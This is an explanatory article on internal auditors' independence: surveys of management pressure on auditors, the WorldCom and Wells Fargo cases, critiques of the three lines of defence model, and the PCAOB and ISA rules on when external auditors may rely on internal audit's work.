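Rittenberg and Patricia Miller, then a partner at Deloitte, studied what they called political pressure on internal auditors. In her slides on the research, Miller defines it as leaders using their authority to manipulate internal audit's work or reports, for personal benefit or to protect the organisation. She and Rittenberg interviewed 23 people from large companies and government, held a focus group, and then ran a short survey of North American chief audit executives. The Journal of Accountancy (2015) puts the sample at 494.

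In the survey, 54.7% of respondents said they had been told at least once to omit or modify an important finding, according to Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors*. The survey also found that 49.0% had been told not to audit a high-risk area, and 31.5% had been told to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone. Rittenberg called the extent of the pressure "shocking" in the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015).

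These figures are hard to interpret because they include anyone who received such an instruction at least once. If a typical respondent had worked for twenty years, with the same independent chance of receiving one each year, an annual chance of about 4% would produce the 55%. But the instructions probably cluster at badly run companies, so many auditors would face almost none and a few would face them constantly. The survey was also voluntary, and auditors who had received such instructions may have been more likely to answer it.

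A much larger survey gave lower numbers. In 2015 the IIA asked internal auditors of all ranks around the world whether anyone had ever directed them to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding. Of the roughly 10,000 who answered, 23% said yes, 65% said never and 11% preferred not to say. Among chief audit executives, 29% said yes. That is little more than half the earlier survey's 55%, though Rittenberg, who also wrote up this survey, took it to corroborate the earlier one. Geography explains little of the gap, because North American answers were close to the global average. The wording may explain more, because "significantly" modifying a "valid" finding is a stricter test than modifying an "important" one, and some instructions to modify a finding are simply corrections.

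The answers about where the pressure came from are more useful for judging the safeguards. Of the audit chiefs who had felt pressure, 38% named the chief executive as a source, 25% operating managers and 24% the chief financial officer (respondents could name several). The IIA recommends that audit chiefs report administratively to the chief executive rather than the finance chief, which would put many of them closer to the most common source of pressure. The change may still be right, since managers often press the people who report to them, and the survey can't separate that effect from a chief executive's own tendency to apply pressure. Reporting to directors is not complete protection either, since 12% named the board and 6% the audit committee.

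Among junior auditors, 44% named their own department as the source of the pressure. Rittenberg suggests that they may have raised trivial points or written them up badly. The audit chief may instead have been passing on pressure from above that the junior auditor could not see. Outright punishment for resisting was rare. About 1% reported a pay cut and 1% a demotion, but a third had been shut out of meetings and 18% had lost opportunities. The Standards offer considerable protection against dismissal but very little against being left out of meetings.

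Internal audit's independence can fail in ordinary ways, without anyone ordering the auditors to suppress anything. In one of Miller's cases, a routine expenses audit found that a newly promoted officer had doctored receipts and charged personal items to the company. He was valuable, and dismissing him would have embarrassed the chief executive who had promoted him, so the question became whether the company could keep him. In another case, an executive gave the chief executive and the board his own version of events before the audit chief could present hers.

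### Internal audit as a training post

Internal auditors are barred from auditing work they did themselves in the previous twelve months, but no comparable rule covers the job they take next, and many companies deliberately make that a management job. Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, describes the practice as hiring or transferring people into internal audit for a short period of training before promoting them out of it. Messier, Reynolds and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function as a Management Training Ground*, report that over half of companies do this.

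Rotating staff through internal audit gives the department people who know the business, and later gives the business managers who understand controls. Executives may also listen more readily to auditors they expect to work with. But a trainee auditing the payments department may be reporting on her future manager.

In *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground and Reporting Lines*, Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) used a case exercise that varied whether the company used internal audit as a training post and whether the auditors reported to senior management or to the audit committee. When internal audit was a training post, auditors who reported to management assessed risk more in line with management's preferences than those who reported to the committee. Auditors' recommendations about an investment also suited management better when internal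 audit was a training post. So far, this supports the usual advice that internal auditors should report to the audit committee.

The third result was not what the researchers expected. Auditors gave more favourable recommendations to the audit committee than to management. Perhaps they felt free to be blunt with managers in private and were more careful in front of directors, as employees often are with outsiders. If so, a board that relies on its reporting line for candour may be hearing less criticism than management does. However, Hoos and colleagues had only 79 experienced internal auditors, about twenty in each of the four groups, and the company was hypothetical, so no real promotions were at stake.

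In *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised...?*, Rose, Rose and Norman asked 74 internal auditors whether they would resist management's aggressive policy for recording revenue when they expected to join senior management later. The prospect of promotion seems to have made them more willing to go along with the policy. Messier and colleagues found that external auditors regarded internal auditors in training posts for future managers as less objective, which affects how far external auditors will rely on their work.

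The risk to independence is greatest when the audit chief is also a trainee. FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* describes programmes that move finance staff into the top audit job for three to five years and then return them to finance. Chambers, then the IIA's president, thought some of these audit chiefs had brought a valuable fresh view, but worried that others would make a colossal error. A board could reduce the danger by keeping trainees off audits of the department they are headed for and by controlling the audit chief's next appointment as well as her current one. Audit committees may be reluctant to do this because they like the practice. One chair who spoke to Tapestry Networks loved the idea of "exporting them back into bigger roles".

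### WorldCom: the right finding under the wrong boss

In 2001 WorldCom, one of the largest US telephone companies, was missing its profit targets. It paid other networks large fees, called line costs, to carry its customers' calls. It should have deducted these running expenses from profit immediately, but Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, had accounting staff record part of them as equipment and other long-lived assets. Companies spread the cost of an asset over many years, so this made current profits look much larger.

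Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit, reported to Sullivan. She could also report to the audit committee, but her department spent most of its time on operational audits, such as looking for savings, and left the accounts largely to Arthur Andersen, the external auditor. In March 2002 she took a dispute over a $400 million reserve to the audit committee. Sullivan gave way but made clear that he didn't want her involved in such matters again.

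That spring her team began an audit of capital spending anyway. Gene Morse, one of the auditors, found large transfers into asset accounts with no paperwork behind them, some labelled "prepaid capacity", a term nobody could explain to him. The team worked partly at night and kept copies of its data because it feared somebody would destroy the evidence. On 11 June Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit until the third quarter. The next day Cooper went to Max Bobbitt, who chaired the audit committee. KPMG, which had just replaced Andersen, also looked at the entries.

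On 25 June WorldCom announced that it had wrongly recorded about $3.8 billion of expenses over five quarters and had dismissed Sullivan. In July it filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history, and investigators eventually put the total fraud at around $11 billion. Sullivan pleaded guilty and received a five-year prison sentence. Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive, received 25 years.

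WorldCom, often cited as proof that internal audit should not report to the finance chief, is better evidence that this reporting line can steer auditors away from a problem than that it can stop a determined auditor. Sullivan, the finance chief, could influence what Cooper's department examined, and for more than a year it did not examine the entries. He could also ask her for a delay, which a more obedient audit chief would have granted. But he could not prevent the discovery, because her team had access to the accounting system and she could go to someone above him.

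WorldCom is also a single case, chosen because the auditors succeeded. If an audit chief elsewhere had agreed to postpone an audit and the finance chief had quietly reversed the entries, no one would have written about it. The case shows that this reporting line doesn't always defeat internal audit, but not how often it does.

### Wells Fargo: the right reporting line and little to show for it

At Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, branch staff had to meet aggressive sales targets, and thousands of them opened accounts and cards that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties to federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles. By then the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years, and it later estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts might have been unauthorised. In 2020 it paid another $3 billion to settle with the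 Justice Department and the SEC.

David Julian, Wells Fargo's chief auditor, reported functionally to the board's Audit and Examination Committee, as the profession recommends, and no finance chief was hiding entries from him. The independent directors' *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) found that internal audit had generally judged the controls for detecting and dealing with sales misconduct to be effective, but had not seen it as its job to ask more broadly why so many employees were cheating.

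This is a failure of scope. A bank can have a good procedure for catching and firing dishonest salespeople, and auditors can test it and find that it works. The number of people caught should then lead somebody to question the sales targets. But the targets were part of a profitable business strategy that senior executives defended, and questioning them was much less comfortable than questioning procedures.

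In January 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, brought charges against several people, including Julian and Paul McLinko, the audit director responsible for the branch business. It accused Julian and McLinko of failing to plan audits that would detect the misconduct and failing to escalate what they knew. In January 2025, after a long hearing before an administrative judge, the OCC ordered Julian to pay $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million, and restricted their future conduct in banking. It fined Claudia Russ Anderson, the branch business's own risk officer, $10 million and banned her from the industry. The penalties reflect the agency's judgment of their fault, not a court's, and the law let all three contest the decisions in a federal appeals court.

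The case shows that reporting directly to the audit committee does not make an auditor look in the right place or pursue a finding firmly. It doesn't show that the arrangement was useless, because nobody knows what internal audit would have reported if Julian had answered to the head of the branches. It is also unclear how much he held back and how much he didn't understand. The audit committee was partly responsible too, since it could have asked for a different audit.

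Personal liability may give internal auditors a reason to speak up that reporting lines can't, because they could be penalized for staying silent. But outside banking, few regulators can fine an internal auditor. The threat could also backfire if auditors protect themselves by documenting every step and spend less time on questions nobody has asked.

### Criticisms of the three lines

Wells Fargo had all three lines of defence in place, an arrangement that Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had already criticised after the financial crisis. Its report, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), concluded that the arrangement had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge the people making the money.

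The three lines give false security when they depend on one another. If each line misses one problem in ten, and the misses are independent, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But the second line often works from the first line's reports, and the third line from the second's. If urgent payments are missing from the ledger, neither the risk team nor internal audit will find them there. The chance that all three miss the problem is then close to the chance that the first one does. Seniority and pay create the same dependence, as at Wells Fargo, where all three lines worked for a bank that was proud of its sales figures.

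Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto, in *The "Four Lines of Defence Model" for Financial Institutions* (2015), identify weaknesses in all three existing lines. Risk-takers in the first line have the wrong incentives. The second line lacks independence and often expertise, and internal audit, the third, can assess risk inadequately or subjectively. Arndorfer and Minto propose a fourth line of external auditors and bank supervisors, whom the chief executive doesn't pay or promote, to exchange information regularly with internal audit.

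The main objection is that a supervisor counted as one of the bank's own lines of defense may lose some distance from the bank, and the bank may treat the supervisor's presence as another reason to relax. Employees might also become more guarded with internal auditors if they knew a regulator would read the notes. And a fourth line can fail along with the other three. The OCC had examiners at Wells Fargo throughout the scandal, and its own review in 2017 found that it had missed chances to act earlier. The exchange of information still seems worth having, and it doesn't require counting the supervisor as a line of defense.

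Tim Leech and Lauren Hanlon make a different complaint in *Three Lines of Defense versus Five Lines of Assurance* (2016), that the older three-lines model left out the chief executive and the board, although they make the decisions that most often ruin companies. Their alternative has five lines: operating units, specialist units such as risk and compliance, internal audit, top executives, and the board. It starts from the company's main objectives, each with an owner who reports how much risk remains after the controls. Internal audit tells the board whether those reports are reliable.

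The 2020 revision partly answers this by bringing both into the model. The IIA concedes in a footnote that the board is logically a line too, but leaves it unnumbered to avoid confusion. The numbering matters less than what internal audit is allowed to examine. Leech and Hanlon's approach would usefully have encouraged an auditor at Wells Fargo to ask about the sales targets themselves. But it also relies heavily on owners reporting honestly on their own objectives, which is management's self-assessment again. Internal audit would need to test the risks directly often enough to know when a report was too optimistic.

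Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya review the dispute over the three lines model in *Three Lines of Defence: A Robust Organising Framework, or Just Lines in the Sand?* (2018). Davies chaired Britain's financial regulator until 2003, the year it described the three lines, and later chaired a large bank, so he has some stake in the answer. They defend the model with qualifications, arguing that banks have often applied it badly, with unclear boundaries and weak second lines, but that no rival has displaced it and supervisors still build on it. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, endorsed the model in its 2015 governance principles, well after the financial crisis.

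No rival has displaced the three lines model, but that is limited support for it because banks adopt what their supervisors expect. A better defence is that most of the failures occurred within the existing lines. A fourth or fifth line would not have made Wells Fargo's auditors more curious or changed whom WorldCom's auditors reported to. Critics can fairly reply that the model calls the third line independent but lets management decide its auditors' pay and next jobs, and that this has encouraged directors to stop asking whether the auditors are independent.

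## When the external auditor may use internal audit's work

An external auditor who wants to use internal auditors' tests in place of her own must judge their independence herself, though directors can take it on trust. If the internal auditors have already tested 25 supplier payments, she may need to test only five, and the company pays for fewer of her hours. But if she is wrong to rely on them, her firm may sign an incorrect opinion, for which it alone is responsible.

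Two standards in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards* govern when the external auditor may use internal audit's work. AS 2605, *Consideration of the Internal Audit Function*, applies to the audit of the financial statements. The accounting profession wrote it for audits from the end of 1991, and the PCAOB adopted it in 2003. AS 2201 applies to the audit of internal control, and it requires the same tests of the internal auditors' competence and objectivity and adds a few rules.

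### The decision, step by step

If a company has an internal audit function, the external auditor has to find out what it does. She asks managers and internal auditors about its place in the company, the professional standards it follows, its audit plan, and any limits on its access to records.

She then considers whether the work is relevant to her audit. A test of payment approvals or a count of warehouse stock is relevant, but a review of how efficiently managers choose suppliers ordinarily isn't. Neither standard requires her to use the internal auditors' work, so she can stop at this point if none of it is relevant or if checking it would take longer than doing the tests herself.

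If the external auditor goes on, she assesses the internal auditors' competence. She looks at their education, experience, professional certificates and training, how the department assigns and supervises its staff, and the quality of its working papers. Their competence can vary by task. A department full of good operational auditors may have nobody who understands how permissions work in the payroll software.

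To judge internal audit's objectivity, the external auditor asks whether the audit chief reports regularly to the board or audit committee, whether directors oversee decisions about the audit chief's employment, and whether the executive the audit chief reports to is senior enough to get the findings acted on. She also asks whether the company keeps internal auditors away from departments where their relatives hold important posts, and from departments where they recently worked or will work next. The question about the next job goes further than the IIA's twelve-month rule, so a company that uses internal audit as a training post can satisfy the IIA and still do badly on this part of the assessment.

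In judging internal audit, the external auditor may use the results of a recent outside quality review and the internal audit profession's own standards. She should also consider testing whether the company follows its policies. The more she plans to rely on internal audit's work, the more thoroughly she should test.

### The floor

The PCAOB sets a minimum for both competence and objectivity in the audit of internal control. The external auditor should not use the work of people who are low in either, however high they are in the other. Above that minimum, greater competence or objectivity lets the auditor use more of the work.

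Suppose the payroll manager's deputy, who has fifteen years' experience, tests the payroll controls. Her knowledge can't make up for her loyalty to her boss, and it may make things worse because she knows which records would look clean. A trainee from another department has no reason to hide anything, but he may not recognise a false approval. Averaging competence and objectivity would give both of them a passable score, and the external auditor would rely on tests that can't detect the problem.

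The floor matters partly because the auditor in this audit may also use tests by other employees, or by outside contractors working for management or the audit committee, if those people pass the same assessment as internal auditors. The PCAOB expects that internal auditors will normally do better on this assessment, since checking is their main job.

### Risk, and what the auditor keeps for herself

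Even when internal auditors are competent and objective, the riskier a control is, the more of the testing the external auditor has to do herself. In the audit of the accounts, she decides how much of their work to use by weighing the size of the amounts, the risk that they are wrong, and how much judgement it takes to evaluate the evidence. Deciding whether a customer in financial trouble will ever pay its bill takes much more judgement than counting pallets in a warehouse.

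Where the amounts are material and either the risk or the judgement involved is high, internal audit's work can reduce the external auditor's own tests but never eliminate them. Examples include large accounting estimates and dealings with related parties, such as a supplier owned by the chief executive's brother. For smaller amounts with low risk and little judgement, the external auditor may decide she needs no direct tests of her own.

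AS 2605 gives two examples of items that might belong in this low-risk group: the existence of prepaid assets and of additions to fixed assets. These examples now look poorly chosen, because WorldCom hid its running costs in these kinds of account. The PCAOB adopted the standard with them about ten months after the company disclosed the fraud, and they are still there. Under the standard, such items only "might" carry a low risk, and an auditor who considered the pressure on WorldCom's profits should have rated them higher. But an account's risk rises once somebody sees a way to misuse it, and a fraudster has good reason to choose the accounts that auditors check least.

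The external auditor must always make the judgements behind the opinion herself, including how large an error must be to matter, how risky each area is, whether the tests are sufficient, and whether management's estimates are reasonable. She can divide responsibility with another accounting firm that audits part of the company, but not with internal auditors.

### Checking the checkers

The external auditor must also evaluate any internal audit work that significantly affects her own procedures. She checks whether the work's scope suited its purpose, whether the working papers show what the internal auditors did and who reviewed it, and whether their conclusions follow from their results. For significant items in the accounts, she repeats part of the testing on the same or similar transactions and compares her results with theirs.

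These two ways of repeating the tests find different faults. Suppose internal auditors report that all 25 payments in their sample had two proper approvals, and the external auditor re-examines five of them at random. If the internal auditors wrongly passed one payment, she has a 20% chance of picking it. If they wrongly passed five, her chance of finding at least one is about 71%. Re-examining the same payments is therefore a fair way to detect generally careless work, but it will probably miss a single slip.

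If the external auditor retests only payments that the internal auditors examined, she can't tell whether they chose an easy sample. To find out, she needs to test other payments, but five of those don't prove much either. If the control fails 9% of the time, all five will look fine about 62% of the time (0.91⁵). Asking how the internal auditors drew their sample, and watching them do it, may be more useful than either kind of retest.

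### Direct assistance

In direct assistance, internal auditors carry out part of the external audit itself, under the external auditor's supervision. This differs from the arrangements described so far, in which the external auditor uses work that internal auditors have already done for their own purposes. In November, for example, the external auditor might ask two internal auditors to test 25 payments that she has selected, using her instructions and forms.

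When internal auditors assist the external auditor directly, she still has to assess their competence and objectivity. She must tell them their responsibilities, the purpose of each test, and any accounting problems that might affect it, and ask them to bring every significant issue to her. She then supervises, reviews and tests their work. She chooses the sample and has much more control than she would if she reviewed work they had already completed, but they are still employees of the company she is auditing.

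Some tasks are off limits to internal auditors, including parts of the confirmation process, in which the external auditor asks a bank or customer to state directly what it holds or owes. The external auditor should choose the items, send the requests and receive the replies herself, because an employee who handles the replies could change them. In February 2023, the IIA objected to language in the PCAOB's proposed confirmation standard that it thought cast doubt on internal auditors' integrity. The final standard still reserves those three tasks for the external auditor, but according to the IIA (2026), the PCAOB also affirmed that internal auditors "can and do play an important role" in direct assistance elsewhere in the audit.

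Like testing for management, direct assistance takes internal auditors away from their own audit plan. The chief financial officer will notice the lower external audit fee, but the lost internal audits are much harder to see. An audit committee that approves the arrangement should probably ask which audits have been dropped from the plan.

### Internal audit as one of the controls

Internal audit's activities are also among the controls that the external auditor evaluates in an audit of internal control. If its monitoring is important to her conclusion about the company's controls, she must test whether the monitoring works. If it does, she may be able to test fewer of the controls it monitors.

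Suppose internal auditors visit each foreign subsidiary every year and test its payments. The external auditor can use their results as evidence that the subsidiaries' payment controls work. Alternatively, she can treat the visits as a control that would catch a subsidiary whose payment controls were failing. She would then check that the visits took place and were thorough, and that managers fixed the problems the internal auditors found.

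The external auditor risks reducing her work twice because of the same internal audit visits, once by using the results as evidence and again by relying on the visits as a control. If the internal auditors only read policies and never opened the ledger, their work is worthless for both purposes, and neither reduction is justified. She also can't ask internal auditors to vouch for their own monitoring, so she has to evaluate it herself.

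Management often relies on internal audit's tests for its own assessment, so one sample of 25 payments can support management's conclusion, internal audit's monitoring and part of the external auditor's opinion. If the approver lent out her password and the sample missed it, all three are wrong for the same reason. The external auditor's own retests are then the only evidence that doesn't depend on that sample, which is a good reason not to make them too small.

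### Three controls, three answers

At the company from earlier sections, an error of $10 million would matter to investors. The company's internal auditors are experienced, their chief reports to the audit committee, and the external auditor has found them competent and objective. How much of their work she can use still depends on the control.

**Year-end journal entries.** A journal entry is a line that an accountant types directly into the ledger, without an invoice or payroll run behind it. As a control, the financial controller approves each entry above a certain size. A single false entry could exceed $10 million, and the person most likely to want one is a senior executive who can pressure the controller. WorldCom's transfers were entries of this kind.

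The external auditor must evaluate the year-end process because it is important to her opinion, and she usually can't test its controls until after the year has closed. She should choose which journal entries to test and question the explanations for them herself. Internal auditors could help under her supervision, for instance by checking that the list of entries is complete. If their chief reports to the finance chief day to day, she also has reason to think they are less objective about these entries than they would be when auditing a warehouse.

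In three-way matching, the company's software compares a supplier's invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record before payment, and blocks the invoice if they disagree. The company pays suppliers $1.2 billion a year, but testing this control requires little judgement. Internal auditors can enter an invoice with the wrong price in a copy of the system and see whether the software blocks it.

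The external auditor can use most of this work. She might repeat the wrong-price test and check who can change how large a difference the software ignores. She should look more closely at blocked invoices that an employee released by hand, because the company then relies on that person's decision instead of the software's protection.

Only certain employees should be able to add people to the payroll or change their pay. Every quarter, a manager compares the list of people with access against their current jobs. It would take 125 invented employees, each paid $80,000 a year, to steal $10 million, but the same access lets somebody change the pay of thousands of employees at once. Without that larger risk, the external auditor might not need to test this control. If internal auditors have repeated the manager's comparison and found no errors, the external auditor can use nearly all of their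 work.

| Control | Risk | Judgement needed to test it | Use of internal audit's tests | What the external auditor still does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end journal entries | High | High | Little | Selects and examines the entries, questions the people who made them |
| Three-way matching | Moderate | Low, except for invoices released by hand | Most | Repeats one system test and samples the hand-released invoices |
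| Payroll access | Low | Low | Nearly all | Reviews the working papers and repeats a small part |

If the payroll manager's deputy had done the comparison, the auditor could use none of the work on payroll access instead of nearly all of it, although the risk would be just as low. She would then have to repeat the work or find somebody suitable to do it. Low risk reduces the amount of evidence she needs, but the evidence must still come from someone impartial.

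These answers are judgements. The PCAOB gives no percentages, and another careful auditor might do more of the work on matching, or less.

### How the "principal evidence" rule came and went

The PCAOB's first standard on internal control, Auditing Standard No. 2 of 2004, was stricter. It required the external auditor to do enough testing herself that her own work provided the "principal evidence" for her opinion. She also had to do certain work herself, such as following transactions through the company's systems from start to finish.

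The rule was meant to stop auditors from signing opinions that rested mainly on the client's own tests. But "principal" had no clear measure. An auditor could not tell whether she needed to do 51% of the tests or could do fewer if she tested the most important controls, so the safe response was to redo many of the client's tests.

The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005) cites a survey of 217 companies, with average revenue of $5 billion, that spent an average of $4.36 million and nearly 27,000 hours on complying with Section 404 in the first year. Companies and others complained to regulators that auditors did not use other people's work enough. The PCAOB agreed that costs were too high. It told auditors that the standard already gave them considerable flexibility, and that redoing other people's work in low-risk areas might add cost without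 improving the audit and could draw their attention away from the controls that mattered.

Guidance could not remove the principal-evidence requirement, however, which the PCAOB had come to see as a barrier to using the work of others. In December 2006 the PCAOB proposed a new standard without the requirement, and in 2007 it adopted the replacement as Auditing Standard No. 5, which later became AS 2201. The auditor still needs sufficient evidence for her opinion, but how much of it she must gather herself now depends on the risk of each control and on who did the other tests. Internal auditors can also help her trace transactions through the company's systems, if she supervises them.

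In the 2007 revision, the PCAOB also dropped an ineffective internal audit function from the list of indicators of a material weakness. The 2004 standard had treated it as a strong indicator at companies that needed an internal audit function, such as very large ones. The PCAOB had also planned to replace the 1991 rules on internal audit (AS 2605) with a single new standard on using the work of others in both audits, but it gave up the plan after public comment.

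A fixed minimum is harder to bargain down than a judgement about risk, which matters when a client is pressing for a lower fee. But it requires the external auditor to do the same overall share of the work at a company with excellent internal auditors as at one with poor ones, and much of the extra work goes into controls that were unlikely to fail.

Under the new approach, some firms relied too much on the work of others. When the PCAOB reported in 2012 on its inspections of internal-control audits for 2010, one of the common faults was that firms had not done enough to check that work. Inspectors look for too much reliance on others and seldom for too little, so this doesn't prove that the old rule was better. A firm that relies on a bad test gets an inspection finding, while a firm that needlessly repeats a test can bill the client for it and hear no complaint from the regulator. Auditors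 therefore have a reason to do too much themselves whatever the standard allows, which probably also explains part of their reluctance to use others' work in 2005.

### The international standard

Outside the United States, most auditors follow ISA 610, *Using the Work of Internal Auditors*, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board revised in 2013. As in the United States, the external auditor assesses the internal audit function's objectivity and competence, but also whether it applies "a systematic and disciplined approach, including quality control". If the function lacks any of the three, the auditor must not use its work.

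This third test separates internal audit from other checking inside a company. A finance manager who checks some payments each month when she has time may be able and honest, but she has no plan, keeps few records, and has nobody reviewing her work. American auditors consider most of the same things when judging competence, since AS 2605 covers working papers, audit programmes and supervision. A good team with poor methods could still pass overall in the United States, but under ISA 610 poor methods alone can rule out using its work.

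Under ISA 610 the auditor must also finally consider whether all the planned reliance, taken together, leaves her involved enough in the audit to take sole responsibility for the opinion. This resembles the old principal-evidence rule but doesn't imply that her own work must supply a particular share of the evidence. It would catch a case that American auditors could miss, in which each decision to rely on internal audit is reasonable but together they leave the external auditor mostly reading other people's files.

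Under the international rules on direct assistance, the company must agree in writing that the internal auditors may follow the external auditor's instructions without interference. The internal auditors must agree in writing to keep matters confidential and report any threat to their objectivity. The internal auditors may not make significant judgements in the audit, or work on anything they have already reported on to management or the board.

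ISA 610 also allows countries to ban direct assistance, and the United Kingdom and Australia do so to protect the auditor's independence. A shareholder who reads that an outside firm has audited the company does not expect the company's own employees to have done some of the tests.

The bans mean that a British external auditor may use an internal auditor's tests of payments if his own boss supervised them, but not if she supervised them herself, which is odd because she would know more about the quality of work she supervised. But outsiders can't see how well she supervised him, and it is easy to check that every tester on the audit team is independent of the company. Whether the rule is worth the extra cost depends on how much of an audit's value comes from appearing independent, and British and American regulators evidently disagree about that.

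The United States has two sets of rules. Auditors of companies outside the PCAOB's remit, mostly private ones, follow *Using the Work of Internal Auditors*, a 2014 standard based on the revised ISA 610. It allows direct assistance under the external auditor's direction, supervision and review. An accounting firm may therefore apply this standard to a private client and the 1991 rules to a listed one.

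### The dispute over rewriting AS 2605

The IIA has asked the PCAOB three times in 2026 to modernise AS 2605, most fully in August. The IIA (2026) argues that AS 2605 is the only standard the PCAOB inherited whose criteria depend on an outside profession that has since replaced its whole framework, with the *Global Internal Audit Standards*. It adds that the PCAOB could borrow from the finished work on ISA 610, and that clearer criteria would reduce duplicate testing and make it easier to predict what inspectors will accept. It stresses that the external auditor would remain solely responsible for the opinion.

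The revised standard it wants would

- require auditors to judge competence and objectivity by whether the internal audit function conforms with the IIA's Standards, in place of the present criteria;
- recognise the five-yearly outside quality assessment as a basis for evaluating the function;
- reflect the audit chief's direct functional reporting line to the board;
- name relevant certificates, including the IIA's own Certified Internal Auditor qualification, as signs of competence.

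Some of this is clearly right. A footnote in AS 2605 still refers to an IIA rulebook that no longer exists. The standard's list of objectivity factors begins with the executive to whom the internal auditor reports and then turns to the board, the reverse of how the profession describes itself. ISA 610 also offers a tested model.

The argument from ISA 610 doesn't support the IIA's main request, however. International auditors consider professional standards among other things, and the revised ISA 610 does not make conformance with the IIA's Standards the test. The PCAOB could align its rules fully with the international ones and still reject that request.

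The IIA's claim that the old criteria have lost their connection to the profession also seems too strong. Most of them concern experience, supervision, working papers and reporting lines, which mattered in 1991 and still do. AS 2605 already allows auditors to use professional internal auditing standards as criteria.

Replacing the present criteria with an outside assessment would also lose the question about internal auditors' next jobs. An outside assessment may be years out of date, and even a recent one covers the function as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the person who tested payroll access understood the software. It would be useful as one piece of evidence, but using it as a substitute for looking would give the external auditor a reason to stop asking questions.

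The IIA has softened its position on this point. In its earlier paper, *PCAOB Auditing Standard 2605*, it wanted external auditors ordinarily to "ensure" that the function had passed such an assessment, but by August 2026 it asked the PCAOB only to recognise assessments as a basis for evaluation. In the earlier paper, the IIA also proposed adding that internal auditors "must comply" with its Standards, which would be strange in a rule for accounting firms because the PCAOB has no authority over internal auditors. The paper also described the audit chief's administrative reporting line to an executive as having no material effect on internal audit's services, which is hard to reconcile with the IIA's own warning about audit chiefs who report to the finance chief.

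The IIA also has an interest in the outcome, because it writes the Standards and awards the certificate. Its estimate of the possible savings relies partly on the KPMG figure it misread.

The IIA's (2026) best argument, made in a letter of 3 September, is that the PCAOB has had so little prompting to act because auditors who faithfully apply outdated criteria comply with the standard. Inspectors therefore find nothing wrong, and the standard never appears on a list of problems. This is true of criteria that make auditors do too much work themselves, because nobody inspects for that, but less true of criteria that make them rely too readily on internal audit, since inspections do sometimes find bad reliance.

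Technology may be a stronger reason to rewrite AS 2605. If internal audit's software examines all 50,000 payments in a year, the external auditor learns little by re-examining five of them. She needs to know whether the software received every payment and applied the right rule, and AS 2605 gives no specific guidance on how to test that. The IIA wants the same criteria to apply whether the external auditor or internal audit uses such tools. That seems sensible for supervision and records, but the external auditor will still have to ask who set up internal audit's software and whether management could change it.

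There is little sign of organised opposition. The PCAOB (2026) received 35 letters in its consultation on standard setting, including from the four largest accounting firms, investor groups and the IIA. The dispute seems to be mostly about priorities. Grant Thornton's *PCAOB standard setting*, which summarises the firm's letter, lists the letter's main subjects as artificial intelligence and digital assets, fraud, breaches of law, and auditor independence. Audit firms might also be wary of a rule that makes it easier for clients to demand reliance on internal audit's work and lower fees, but this is a guess.

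The PCAOB has moved away from rewriting AS 2605 since 2024. Its agenda in November of that year included a project to consider updating the standard (CPA Practice Advisor, *Here’s What’s On the Updated PCAOB Standard-Setting, Rulemaking Agendas*, 2024). After a change of leadership, the PCAOB dropped nearly all of its pending projects in May 2026 and kept only its monitoring of technology from the previous year's agenda (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects*, 2026).

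The PCAOB's new agenda, last updated in November 2026, has no project on internal audit. *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists work on fraud, breaches of law, companies at risk of failure, auditor independence, and auditors' letters for underwriters. Other inherited standards may follow "at a later date". The IIA has asked the PCAOB to consider AS 2605 together with the fraud standard, because internal auditors are often among the first to notice fraud. The fraud project is still at the planning stage, so it is probably the IIA's best chance for now.

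## What studies show about internal audit's effect on controls and external audits

The IIA's case for rewriting AS 2605 assumes that internal auditors' work saves companies money without harming the external audit. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption and have also studied whether internal audit improves a company's controls and discourages its executives from breaking the law.

The data in these studies are poor. Listed companies publish their audit fees and material weaknesses but almost nothing about their internal auditors, so researchers rely heavily on surveys that heads of internal audit fill in about their own departments. Several studies use the Global Auditing Information Network, a benchmarking survey that the IIA runs. The IIA has shared the answers with some academics in confidence.

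### Fees and delay

External audit fees should be lower when the external auditor uses internal audit's tests. Felix, Gramling and Maletta (2001), in *The Contribution of Internal Audit as a Determinant of External Audit Fees*, tested this with a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others, such as company size, constant. They found that fees were significantly lower where internal audit contributed more to the external audit.

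*Internal audit and audit fees*, by contrast, reports that among the 300 largest listed companies in Australia, those with an internal audit function paid higher external audit fees, and that the link had grown stronger since 2000. Prawitt, Sharp and Wood (2011), in *Reconciling Archival and Experimental Research*, explain that surveys and experiments suggest internal audit can lower fees, while studies based on company records generally show either no relation or higher fees.

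Much of this disagreement probably comes from measuring different things. A board worried about its foreign subsidiaries might hire six more internal auditors and also pay the external auditor to visit more of the subsidiaries. The external audit fee would then rise along with the size of internal audit, even if every test the internal auditors ran saved the external auditor an hour. *Some evidence on the impact of internal audit on external audit fees*, a French study, distinguishes the complementary effect, in which companies that want more checking buy more of every kind, from the substitution effect, in which one kind of checking replaces another. A study that records only whether a company has internal audit will mostly pick up the complementary effect.

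Mat Zain, Zaman and Mohamed, in *The effect of internal audit function quality and internal audit contribution*, found that external audit fees were higher at companies with better internal audit and lower where the external auditor relied on internal audit's work. They surveyed both the internal and the external auditors of the same companies. Earlier researchers had mostly asked only the internal auditors, who have an obvious reason to overstate how much they helped the external auditor.

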